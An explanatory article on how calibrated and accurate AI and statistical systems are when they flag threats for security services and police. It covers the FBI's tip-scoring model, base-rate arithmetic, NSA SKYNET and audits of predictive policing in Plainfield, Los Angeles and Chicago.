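# Calibration and false alarms when AI systems generate threat hypotheses for security services

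## What is an AI-generated threat hypothesis, and who uses such systems?

A threat hypothesis is a testable claim, offered for investigation, that a particular person, group or state is planning or doing something harmful. An example is "This man intends to attack a school next week." Analysts in security services (domestic security and intelligence agencies, and police units with the same task) have long written such claims. AI systems now do part of this work by sorting incoming tips, ranking people and messages, summarising what callers said and searching old records for connections.

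Real threats are rare among the cases a service examines, so most of the hypotheses and alerts these systems produce turn out to be wrong. A wrong one that reaches an analyst is a false alarm, and a real threat that neither the system nor the analyst raised is a miss. A service can't avoid either entirely, and to handle them sensibly it needs to know how far to trust each hypothesis or alert. This is why calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, is of interest. If a system is well calibrated, about one in ten of the claims it puts at 10% should prove true.

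A threat hypothesis is a claim about who is planning what. An investigator can test it by working out what else should be true if it holds, such as a purchase, a journey or a second account, and then checking. People often use "threat" loosely to cover alerts and scores too. An alert means only that something matched a rule, such as a transfer above a set sum or a login from an unusual country. A score is a number attached to a person or a tip, and its meaning depends on what the builders trained the model to predict.

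An analyst who sees a score of 0.9 beside a tip may read it as the hypothesis "this person is probably dangerous" when the number estimates something else. The tip line of the FBI, the US federal law enforcement and domestic security agency, is a useful example because the US government has published a definition of the tip line's score.

### One tip, from intake to outcome

The FBI's National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia receives calls and electronic tips from the public and from companies, on anything from terrorism to theft and public corruption. It received an average of about 4,300 a day in 2024, a rate of roughly 1.6 million a year. The Washington Times (2024) reported a record of more than 7,000 in one day that September.

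On 31 August 2025 Google told the centre about comments that a YouTube user had posted a few days earlier, including a threat to shoot twenty Black children at a preschool. This account comes from *Carteret County Man Arrested After Threatening to “Shoot Up” Black Children* (2025), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in eastern North Carolina. The release does not mention AI, so where AI is used has to be inferred from the government's general descriptions of the tip line.

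FBI director Kash Patel wrote in an op-ed, carried on the Fox News page *Kash Patel Uncovers Secret FBI Documents*, that AI tools transcribe calls to the bureau's intake centre, draft a summary of the threat and scan the database for similar open cases.

The FBI uses a model to score tips. The Department of Justice, the FBI's parent department, listed it in its 2023 inventory of AI uses as "Complaint lead value probability", in operation since September 2019. The model uses the synopsis of a call or the text of an electronic tip to estimate the probability that the tip has "lead value". The department's examples of lead value are a referral to a partner agency, the drafting of a Guardian (a record in the bureau's threat-tracking system) and the presence of a threat to life. The score is therefore largely a forecast of what FBI staff will do with the tip, rather than of whether the threat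 is real. For example, a convincing bomb hoax has high lead value because staff must pass it on.

The model can also score a real threat too low. The department says the model was trained on historical records generated by reviewers of complaints. If those reviewers tended to close rambling letters, the model will have learned to score such letters low, including one from a man who intends to carry out a threat. The model scored synopses before AI tools began to draft them, and Patel did not explain how the model and those tools now connect. If the model works from the drafted summary, it cannot use any detail that the drafting tool leaves out.

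The hypothesis forms somewhere between the summary and the database search. A match with an earlier complaint can turn one ugly remark into a claim about a person with a history. In the preschool case, a machine was hardly needed to form the claim because the poster had written it out himself. Patel and the department describe tools that give a human examiner the summary, the matches and the score, which the examiner uses to form a view. Neither describes a model that proposes, unprompted, who is planning what.

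The next step is triage, or deciding which tips staff examine first, later or not at all. The Department of Justice wrote in another, undated inventory entry that the tips scored as highest priority go first in the queue for human review. According to the 2023 entry, so many social media posts were directed to the FBI that only those scoring above a set threshold went forward, and nobody reviewed the rest.

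Officials have given accounts of human review that do not quite agree. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* quotes Jacqueline Maguire, a senior FBI official for science and technology, as saying that a human assesses every tip. That can be true only if a post below the threshold does not count as a tip. In 2024, Cynthia Kaiser of the bureau's cyber division said that staff judge each tip first and the model then checks for anything they missed. In a September 2019 email that FedScoop obtained, an FBI IT specialist described two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow". The FBI blacked out how reviewers had marked them. The specialist expected more such cases once the system went live.

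Fox News reported that Google had already linked the account behind the preschool threat to an email address, phone numbers and a street address, and that investigators traced its IP address. Federal agents and local deputies arrested a man on 1 September, the day after the tip. He later pleaded guilty and received two years in prison for communicating online threats, according to *Newport Man Sentenced to 2 Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026).

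That outcome is hard to record. His conviction confirmed the hypothesis that he had made criminal threats, but he was arrested before anyone could test the hypothesis that he was about to attack a preschool. The prosecutors still credited the FBI with "preventing a shooting". If the record has a single box for "real threat", somebody has to decide whether to tick it, and that decision affects any later measure of the system's accuracy.

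### How much these agencies use AI

The Justice Department counted 19 AI uses at the FBI in 2024 and 50 in 2025, 27 of them for law enforcement, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. When the 2025 inventory appeared in January 2026, none of the bureau's deployed high-impact uses had completed the required risk management steps. By October 2026, Patel put the total above 140, according to WRGA's *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026), a reprint of a Fox News story.

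He also said that the bureau had only ever had two or three test uses when he took over. That is hard to reconcile with the department's count of 19 for the year before, or with a tip model that had been running since 2019. The newer total may not be comparable either, because Patel did not define what he was counting, whereas the department's inventory lists uses reported under federal rules and merges some widely shared tools into department-wide entries. Use has clearly grown a great deal, but these figures don't show how much of the growth concerns threats to life and how much concerns translation or contracts.

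Patel has gone further and credited AI with stopping attacks. "We stopped a school massacre in North Carolina because we got a tip," he told the broadcaster Sean Hannity, adding that AI had allowed the bureau to triage it. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) reports the quotation and a similar claim about a school shooting in New York, but gives no case details for the latter. The North Carolina claim appears to refer to the preschool case, since the state, the target and the tip all match. Court papers and press releases document the tip, the arrest and the plea, but not what score the tip received, whether the score moved it up the queue, or whether an examiner would have read an explicit threat forwarded by Google just as fast without a score.

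In CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*, the bureau's deputy director, Christopher Raia, made the more modest claim that AI helps it identify and act on threats faster. A gain in speed is plausible for a centre with thousands of tips a day. Tips do seem to matter. According to *FBI Report*, a notice from WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities, the FBI's review of active shooter incidents in 2025 counted 34 and added a section on potentially averted ones, crediting observations, tips and other information given to authorities.

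In *Statement of Kash Patel*, his May testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Patel (2026) asked for an additional $166.1 million and 328 positions for counterterrorism, partly to develop AI-powered capabilities for responding to terrorism events around the world. He also described a new joint centre whose staff work to "proactively identify networks" of domestic terrorists. Identifying networks is much closer to generating threat hypotheses than sorting a queue is, though Patel did not say that the centre uses AI for it.

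Much less is public about Britain, where people cannot use freedom of information law to get records from the intelligence agencies. Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, published in November 2026, therefore relies largely on inference. Directors of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, have said that their staff use AI to analyse very large amounts of data. The campaign group concluded from these statements, and from practice in the police and in other countries, that the agencies can probably use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. Its larger worry is a shift from using data to check known threats to using it to predict unknown ones. This is a reasonable guess about where the technology leads.

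### How to count right and wrong answers

Judging any of these systems requires four counts. Suppose a system examines 1,000 tips, of which 20 are real threats. These numbers are invented, and real threats are usually much rarer.

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases examined that are real threats, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%, so it misses four. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats, here 16 of 114, or about 14%. An official can correctly call this system "80% accurate" while an analyst correctly complains that about six of every seven flags waste her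 time. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 8, which means the system is eight times as likely to flag a real threat as a harmless case.

Two further terms apply once the system attaches probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give real threats higher scores than harmless cases, whether or not the scores are accurate as probabilities. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual share of real threats. If the system gives every flagged tip a probability of 14% and every other tip 0.45%, it is calibrated, because those are the true shares in each row. If it gives the flagged tips 90% instead, the ranking and therefore the discrimination are unchanged, but an analyst who takes the number at face value will be badly misled. A system that gives all 1,000 tips a probability of 2% is calibrated but useless, because it has no discrimination.

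The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It reflects both qualities, and lower is better. It is 0.018 for the calibrated system, 0.020 for the one that puts everything at 2%, and 0.084 for the overconfident one. The calibrated system scores only slightly better than the useless 2% system, which is typical when the base rate is low.

### What the agencies publish

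Agencies publish almost none of these numbers. The FBI has not published its tip model's sensitivity, false positive rate or precision, or any comparison of its scores with outcomes. When FedScoop requested the records, the bureau redacted much of them, including a section on "scores", and declined to answer questions. A privacy assessment of the tip database, approved in 2020, did not mention AI, although the algorithms were already on FBI servers. The only accuracy figure in Patel's op-ed, roughly 80%, is for translation.

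The government has reasons to withhold some of this information. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page notes that the department withholds some details as sensitive to law enforcement, and a published threshold could help people write threats that fall below it. An overall error rate would reveal much less. The department also answered "yes" to an inventory question about whether it could monitor or audit the tip model's performance, so someone could probably produce the figures. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* want error rates under the FBI's own working conditions, along with the training data, the tests and the checks for drift over time.

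Even complete internal figures would omit the outcomes of tips that nobody investigated, a problem statisticians call selective labels. The bureau cannot know how many of the social media posts below the threshold were real threats unless a poster goes on to act and somebody traces the post back.

Evidence about how such systems perform therefore has to come from elsewhere, and it transfers imperfectly. Police auditors have compared flagged people and places with later crimes, but shootings and burglaries are much more common than terrorist plots. Declassified reviews of intelligence failures cover the right subject, but governments tend to commission them after a disaster, so they include much less about warnings that came to nothing. Staff in companies' security operations centres, who monitor computer networks and investigate alerts, can often settle within hours whether a login was hostile.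 This lets them count false alarms, which intelligence services can rarely do, but a login is easier to judge than a person's intentions. In laboratory studies, the experimenters know the right answer to every case because they wrote the cases, but those cases are tidier than real tips and involve threats far more often.

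## Why are most warnings about rare threats false, even from an accurate system?

A system can classify 99.9% of the people it examines correctly and still be wrong about 99% of the people it flags. Harmless people outnumber dangerous ones by so much that a tiny error rate among the harmless produces far more false alarms than there are real threats.

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, 500 are plotting an attack. The security service runs a system over everybody's records, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The system flags 450 plotters and misses 50. It also flags 0.1% of the 49,999,500 harmless people, which is about 50,000. Only 450 of the about 50,450 people flagged are plotters, a precision of just under 0.9%, so an analyst will open about 112 flagged files for every plotter she finds.

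A system that never flagged anybody would be more accurate than this one in the everyday sense, because it would classify 99.999% of the population correctly.

### The same sum in odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer and makes it easier to see which number matters. Write P(plotter | flag) for the probability that a person is a plotter, given that the system has flagged him. Then:

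P(plotter | flag) = P(plotter) × P(flag | plotter) ÷ P(flag)

P(harmless | flag) = P(harmless) × P(flag | harmless) ÷ P(flag)

Divide the first line by the second and P(flag) cancels. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the flag, here 500 to 49,999,500, or 1 to 99,999. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 0.1%, which is 900. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 111 after the flag, which is the same 0.9% probability. The flag is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 900, but the odds started at about 1 to 100,000.

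If 1 in 100,000 cases is a real threat, half of all flags will be right only if the system is 99,999 times as likely to flag a real threat as a harmless case. A system that catches 90% of real threats would therefore need a false positive rate of about 9 in a million.

| System | Sensitivity | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 0.1% | 450 | 50,000 | 0.9% |
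| Catches every plotter | 100% | 0.1% | 500 | 50,000 | 1.0% |
| A tenth of the false flags | 90% | 0.01% | 450 | 5,000 | 8.3% |
| Half of all flags right | 90% | 0.0009% | 450 | 450 | 50% |

Cutting false positives raises precision far more than catching more plotters, which barely changes it. The other way to raise precision is to examine a group in which plotters are more common. Suppose the service examined only 5,000 people with some link to a known plotter, and 100 of them were plotters. The same system would flag 90 plotters and about five harmless people, for a precision of 95%. But it would miss the other 400 plotters, because they were not among the people examined.

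Most people who hear that a test is 99% accurate take a positive result to be about 99% certain. Psychologists call this error base rate neglect. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, which surprised Axelsson too. Software can make a similar mistake. A model trained on files in which half the people were plotters will overstate the probability that other people are plotters until someone corrects it for the real base rate.

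### From computer networks to terrorists

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined software that detects computer break-ins, using the example of a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Two records in 100,000 are then evidence of an attack, which is twice the base rate of plotters in the invented country. Even a detector that caught every such record would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Detector sensitivity mattered much less. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, cutting sensitivity from 100% to 70% lowered the share of real alarms from two-thirds to 58%.

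Axelsson assumed these numbers for an imaginary office, but his conclusion depends mainly on the ratio of attacks to ordinary activity. He expected that ratio to fall, because faster computers would log more records without a matching rise in attacks.

The same arithmetic entered political debate after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when US agencies took an interest in searching large databases for signs of terrorist planning. Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that such searches could not work. Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer who specialised in matching records, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

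The first problem was that a model had too few attacks to learn from. A retailer can learn what a good customer looks like from millions of purchases, and a bank can learn to spot fraud from many thousands of known cases a year. The United States had seen only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned differently. An agency could instead flag anything unusual, but law-abiding people do unusual things all the time, and a terrorist who knew about the search could take care to act normally.

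The second objection concerned the low base rate of terrorists. The law professor Jeffrey Rosen considered a system built to find the 19 hijackers. If it were 99% accurate and searched nearly 300 million Americans, it would wrongly flag about 3 million of them as potential terrorists.

Jonas and Harper's most interesting evidence was a real list. Days after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, wrote a program to pick out people whose characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, might suggest terrorist ties. It produced 1,200 names, five of them hijackers. Jonas and Harper describe this as a false positive rate above 99%, but they are describing precision: more than 99% of the people on the list were innocent. The false positive rate, in the sense of the share of harmless people flagged, was about 4 in a million (1,195 out of nearly 300 million).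 Since the list included five of the 19 hijackers, its likelihood ratio was about 66,000, some seventy times better than that of the system in the invented country. Precision was still only 0.4% because the base rate, 19 people in 300 million, was far lower.

Twelve hundred names is a manageable number for the FBI, and a list that short with five hijackers on it would have been an excellent result in August 2001. But Asher built the program after the hijackers and their methods were known. Nobody can say how many of the five a program written that August would have caught, and this seems to me the stronger half of the objection.

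 Hindsight had supplied the pattern that a real search would have had to discover.

Jonas and Harper accepted computer searches of records but wanted investigators to begin with known suspects and follow their connections. Officials already knew of two of the hijackers, and others had shared addresses, phone numbers or a credit card with fellow plotters. Like the search of 5,000 linked people, this approach works because it starts from a group in which plotters are much more common. Harper (2007) repeated the argument to a Senate committee a month later, adding that the false positives would put Americans under investigation for lawful behaviour.

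In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a committee of the US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, judged the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It also found little evidence that anyone had properly evaluated existing programmes.

The National Research Council expected more from narrower uses. It expected searches that start from a known suspect to be very useful, and it thought software could learn to screen airport baggage. Many travellers pack forbidden items by accident, which gives the software examples to learn from, and an inspector can open a bag to check whether the machine was right. The council expected minimal benefits when there were no such examples and no suspect to start from.

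### SKYNET

Real figures for such systems are scarce. The best known come from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of classified slides that the news site The Intercept later published. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Its records of about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan showed when and where people used them but not what they said. The agency searched these records for phones whose owners behaved like known couriers.

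The NSA had only seven known courier phones to learn from. Its analysts held out each one in turn, trained a model on the other six and a random sample of Pakistani phones, which they treated as harmless, and checked whether the model could pick out the held-out phone. The NSA reported a false positive rate of 0.18% when the model missed half of the couriers. The rate fell to 0.008% after the analysts added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training examples.

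Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* multiplied the first rate by 55 million and got about 99,000 false hits. The second rate gives about 4,400. Precision depends on how many couriers there were, which the slides do not state. If there were 500, the better model would have found 250, for a precision of about 5%. If there were 50 couriers, precision would have been about 0.6%.

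Even these estimates are uncertain, because they rest on few cases. The analysts measured the false positive rate on 100,000 phones, so 0.008% amounts to eight phones. They measured sensitivity on seven couriers, so each hit or miss moves it by 14 percentage points. Among the 100 highest-scoring phones, six were numbers that the agency was already targeting, against 0.13 expected by chance. That 46-fold improvement is a sign that the model had found something. But an agency targets a phone because it suspects the owner, so the six hits show a match with earlier suspicions, and the slides give no outcome for the other 94.

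Press reports connected SKYNET with drone strikes, and the data scientist Patrick Ball criticized its method. Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned whether the agency had used the results to choose targets. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounts the dispute and considers it more likely that such tools were one source among several for human analysts. The slides describe the results as preliminary, and nobody outside the agency knows what became of the system. Whether 5% is acceptable depends almost entirely on what happened to the other 95%.

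### What a second test can do

Defenders of data mining accept the arithmetic. Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy centre, testified at the same Senate hearing as Harper. In his testimony, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), he calculated that a 99.9% accurate test for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million Americans would flag about 100 innocent people for each guilty one. He objected that no sensible agency would run one test once and treat everyone it flagged as guilty.

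A second test can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the service in the invented country runs another test, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, on the 50,450 people it has already flagged. If the two tests make their errors independently, the second clears all but about 50 of the harmless people and still flags 405 of the plotters. Precision rises from 0.9% to 89%. The second test multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a plotter by another 900, from 1:111 to about 8:1. It also misses 45 more plotters, bringing the total to 95.

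The benefit of a second test depends on its errors being independent of the first test's, meaning that a harmless person flagged by the first is no more likely than any other harmless person to be flagged by the second. Two tests that use the same phone records will not be independent, because both may misclassify a long-distance lorry driver as a courier. If the second test repeats every error of the first, precision stays at 0.9%. If it repeats only one error in ten, about 5,000 harmless people remain on the list and precision is about 8%.

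Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, tested a version of the idea by simulation. They created 1,000 groups of five people, made 2% of the groups terrorist cells, and gave everyone a noisy suspicion score and links to other people, about half of them in the same group. In a second pass, the program averaged each person's score with those of their contacts. This usually lowered an innocent person's unusually high score, because their contacts had low ones, and raised a terrorist's low score. The second pass did better than the first at every threshold. In another version, the program looked up links only for the most suspicious 2% and their contacts, and needed complete records on about a tenth of the population.

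However, the simulated terrorists made up 2% of the population, 2,000 times the plotters' share in the invented country. A method that improves the ranking at 2% may still have very low precision when only 0.001% of people are plotters. Jensen and colleagues also pointed out that the method gains almost nothing against a lone attacker, and that it fails when the first test makes the same mistake about a whole group. For example, members of an extended family who travel often and send money abroad could all score high, and averaging their scores would then reinforce the error.

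The critics had also made an independence assumption. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, told Congress that monthly screening with an error rate of 0.1% could wrongly identify 3 million Americans a year. That is roughly the monthly figure added up over the year, which assumes that each month's screening would flag different people. Jensen and colleagues thought it would mostly flag the same people, and that the society had overstated the total by as much as a factor of ten.

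Taipale also proposed a way around the shortage of examples. Attacks are rare, but the steps towards them, such as identity theft, weapons purchases and money transfers, are much more common, so a system could learn to recognise each of those. This works up to a point, but most people who steal identities are ordinary criminals, so even a good detector of identity theft provides only weak evidence of terrorism. A service would need several such signs together, and would again have to ask whether they are independent.

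The two sides agreed more than their rhetoric suggested. Taipale quoted a blog post in which Jonas had said that data mining can be quite useful for deciding which of an overwhelming number of subjects to pursue first. Hardly anyone disputes that, but people still disagree about whether an agency should scan a whole population in which almost nobody has done anything to attract suspicion. Data mining is easier to justify for a tip line, because somebody has already found each case worrying enough to report.

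### When a 1% chance is worth acting on

Warnings can be useful even when most of them are false. A marketing campaign can make money even if 95% of its letters are thrown away, because each wasted letter costs only about a dollar. Jonas and Harper used this example to show how different terrorism is, but it also shows that the burden of false alarms has to be weighed against the benefit of correct warnings.

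Let p be the probability that a flagged person is a plotter, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting on the flag risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Ignoring it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a flag is worth acting on when its chance of being correct is above about 0.1%. Flags in the invented country have a 0.9% chance, so they are well worth acting on. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 2%, and they are not worth acting on.

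F depends on what the service does next. If the first step is a ten-minute check of existing records, all 50,450 checks would take about five working years, which a large agency could manage. Investigating each person for a full week would take nearly 1,200 working years. The same flag can therefore justify a database search without justifying a home visit, let alone an arrest or a missile strike. Taipale wanted data mining restricted in this way, so that it could prompt further screening but never automatically trigger serious consequences.

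The formula assumes that acting prevents the attack. If a quick check would recognise only half of the plotters, M should count for only half as much. The formula also treats each case alone, but a service has a limited number of investigators. Time spent on a 0.9% flag is taken from a better lead, so F has to include what that lead would have yielded. People will also disagree about M and F, as Jensen and colleagues accepted, and no calculation can settle how much an innocent person's privacy is worth.

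### When the system writes the hypothesis

So far the system has attached one number to each person. An AI system that proposes threat hypotheses has many more possible outputs, because it can combine people, targets, methods and dates. With 200 people of interest, 100 targets, 10 methods and 12 months, there are 2.4 million different plots with a single attacker, and including accomplices would add more.

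Suppose one of these 2.4 million stories is true, and the system compares them all with travel and purchase records. If one false story in 1,000 fits the records by coincidence, about 2,400 will fit. An analyst who sees one of these false stories, with a note that a false story would fit by chance only one time in 1,000, has good reason to be impressed unless she knows how many stories the system tried.

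A language model may go straight to a story that fits the facts it was given, without listing the alternatives. That story is one of a vast number it could have written, and it fits because the model wrote it to fit, so the facts that prompted it cannot also confirm it. Asher's list had the same flaw. An investigator needs evidence that the story predicts and that the system did not see.

More data makes coincidences easier to find. If 20 unrelated habits are each found in only 5% of people, 64% of people will have at least one of them. With 100 such habits, more than 99% will. The National Research Council made the same point about travel, purchases, messages and money, noting that searching more of them jointly increases the number of ordinary people who look anomalous.

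Repeated reports can also cause false alarms if a system counts them as independent evidence. Suppose a neighbour complains about a man three times, creating three records. The man's prior probability of being a threat is 1 in 1,000, and one complaint has a likelihood ratio of 10. A system that treats the records as three independent sources multiplies the odds by 1,000 and reports a probability of about 50%. If the second and third complaints add nothing new, the correct probability is about 1%. The National Research Council doubted that anyone could combine such evidence reliably for terrorism in general, because the calculation needs assumptions about independence and attacks are too rare to test those assumptions.

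Each uncertain detail also makes a threat hypothesis less likely to be true as a whole. The committee described an imaginary intercept in which a caller in the Detroit area tells someone in Pakistan that his brother's coming "marriage" will be like that of a "dead infidel" some years ago, "similar but bigger". The analyst in the example decides that "marriage" means a suicide attack, the infidel is the Oklahoma City bomber, the weapon will be a fertiliser bomb, and the target is in the United States. If each step has a 50% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole reading has a probability of about 6%.

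Each detail added to a threat hypothesis can only lower its probability, yet it makes the story more convincing because the parts seem to explain one another. People who judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. This fallacy is a particular danger when language models write the hypotheses, because they easily produce fluent detail.

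A 6% chance of a major bombing is still well above the cost threshold for a search. The committee imagined searching the records of gardening suppliers, but nearly everyone who buys fertiliser has a garden, so the search has the same base rate problem. Details help here, because a story that names a material and a month gives investigators somewhere to look, and a match on a fact the system had not seen would be strong evidence. To learn from the result, a service has to give the central claim and the details separate probabilities. Otherwise it will record a warning of a real plot as a false alarm if the date was wrong.

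## How often have systems that flag people and places been right?

When people other than the developers have checked, between one in six and one in a thousand flags have proved right. The figures are hard to compare because "right" has meant a burglary inside a box on a map, a murder victim's name on a list, or a reviewer's opinion that a passenger deserved a closer look. The harm done by wrong flags depends on what officers did with them, though defenders of these systems often argue that it is small because a flag is only a lead.

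### Boxes on a map

The clearest count of correct predictions comes from Plainfield, New Jersey, whose police department bought a program called Geolitica (PredPol until 2021). The program used past crime reports to make 80 predictions a day, each for one type of crime during one police shift in an area about 500 feet square. Journalists compared these predictions with the crimes in the city's police reports from February to December 2018 for The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

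If officers visit a predicted box and no burglary follows, it is usually hard to tell whether the program was wrong or the officers frightened the burglar away. Plainfield avoided this problem because its police barely used the software. Officials said that any officer in a predicted box was there by coincidence. The journalists removed the 129 predictions that coincided with a patrol and kept the other 23,631. They counted a prediction as right if police reports showed a crime of the predicted type in the box during the shift. They drew the boxes slightly larger than the company did, which favoured the software.

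| Predicted crime | Predictions | Crimes reported | Reported crimes that a prediction matched | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |

Gizmodo put the success rate across all crime types at less than half a percent. Sensitivity was also low, at 10%, because the program anticipated only 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it was predicting.

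The Markup concluded that the program did slightly better than picking places at random. A rough calculation suggests it did better than that, at least for robberies and assaults. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 470 boxes of the size the journalists used. If robberies and assaults were spread evenly over the city and the day, about three of the 5,722 predictions would have been right by chance. The program got 32 right, though some of those pointed to the same incident. For burglaries, chance would have produced about four correct predictions, and the program matched eight burglaries.

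Crime is spread unevenly, so predicting it ten times better than chance is less impressive than it sounds. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which 4.5% of the city's blocks had half of all reported incidents. A patrol that kept to those blocks would encounter crime at about eleven times the average rate without any software, although the researchers identified the blocks with hindsight. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, wrote in a thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

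The audit could use only reported crime, and a 2019 government survey found that only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. If unreported robberies and assaults matched the predictions as often as reported ones did, the true success rate would still be only about 1.4%, rather than 0.6%.

A system with a low hit rate can still do better than human analysts. Los Angeles police used the same software against car theft and theft from cars. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, the city's police watchdog, describes a field trial in three parts of Los Angeles and two districts of Kent, in England. Crime was almost twice as likely in the locations the algorithm chose as in those police analysts chose. Patrols sent to the algorithm's locations cut expected crime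 by 7.4%, twice the reduction from patrols sent to the analysts' locations. However, the software's developers co-wrote the trial's study, and a separate field experiment with a different predictive method found no reduction in property crime.

The Office of the Inspector General also could not determine whether the software worked in ordinary use. Reported patrol time in the predicted boxes rose by 41% between 2017 and 2018 while vehicle crime fell by 3%, but the department's two tracking systems gave very different figures for patrol time. For one part of the city, one recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the other 901. The most visited box in January 2019, with 458 visits, contained a police building.

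Those records do show that 74% of the 24,247 visits to flagged places that month lasted less than a minute, so most were probably just a police car driving past. A wrong prediction that leads only to a drive-by does very little harm, and the claim that a flag is only a lead is fairly accurate for these boxes.

### Names on a list

A wrong flag on a person can do much more harm. In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List, meant to identify those at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND, an American research institute. The model used two inputs: how many people arrested with a person later became homicide victims, and how many people arrested with those co-arrestees did. It used these to estimate the person's own chance of being killed, not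 their chance of shooting someone.

Chicago had 405 homicides over the following year, and three of the victims were on the list. Precision was 0.7%, and sensitivity was the same because the list had about as many people as there were homicides. A person on the list was still 233 times as likely to die by homicide as the average resident. Like the flag in the previous section's invented country, the list was strong evidence, but homicide was so rare that a person on the list was very unlikely to be killed.

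A longer list would have included more victims, but with even lower precision. Another 17,754 people had at least one link to a homicide victim, and 64 of them died by homicide that year. Adding them all would have raised sensitivity to about 17%, but the police would then have had about 270 people to watch for every victim on the list.

The department sent the names to district commanders with almost no guidance. In interviews, commanders mostly described telling officers to make contact with the people listed, either by visiting them at home or when they happened to see them. Open Casebook's *Chicago PD Predictive Policing* describes one of these visits, in mid-2013, when police came to Robert McDaniel's front door.

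Saunders and colleagues estimated the list's effect by comparing people on it with people who had similar scores but were not on it. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the listed group in age, arrests and past police contact. People on the list were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded street contact with police in the next year. They were no less likely to be shot or killed. Their odds of being arrested for a shooting were 2.9 times as high, although this estimate is based on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the comparison group.

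The police department's explanation was that after a shooting, officers looked through the list of likely victims for possible suspects. The researchers thought this might have helped to solve shootings, and they found no convincing sign that the list had provoked any. But an arrest is not a conviction, and officers who check listed people first will arrest more of them even if those people are no more likely to be guilty. Being treated as "only a lead" was the harm in this case, because it brought the police to these people.

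The model's developers later reported that 29% of a newer version's top 400 subjects were involved in gun violence over 18 months. The pilot's figure was 6.8% over 12 months, counting both people shot and people arrested for shootings. Better modelling probably explains much of the gain, but if the newer figure also counts arrests, some of the gain could come from officers using the list to decide whom to arrest.

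Police in Los Angeles chose people by a points system instead of a statistical model. Under the Chronic Offender Program, part of a scheme called Operation LASER, analysts originally gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun and a record of violent crime. They added one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Each part of the city was to list at least its 12 highest scorers, regardless of how many dangerous people it had.

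The Office of the Inspector General found 637 people in the program's database. Of these, 112 had no points, apparently because officers had recommended them informally. Detailed scores existed for 255 people, of whom 44% had no more than one recorded arrest for a violent crime and about half had no recorded arrests for a gun crime.

The inspector general never calculated a hit rate, and it's hard to see how anybody could have, because the department had not settled what listing someone was supposed to predict. The program began as a way to remove offenders from a neighbourhood, so an arrest counted as success. Later documents described its aim as deterring them, which made the absence of an arrest a success. The department could therefore have counted almost any outcome as a success.

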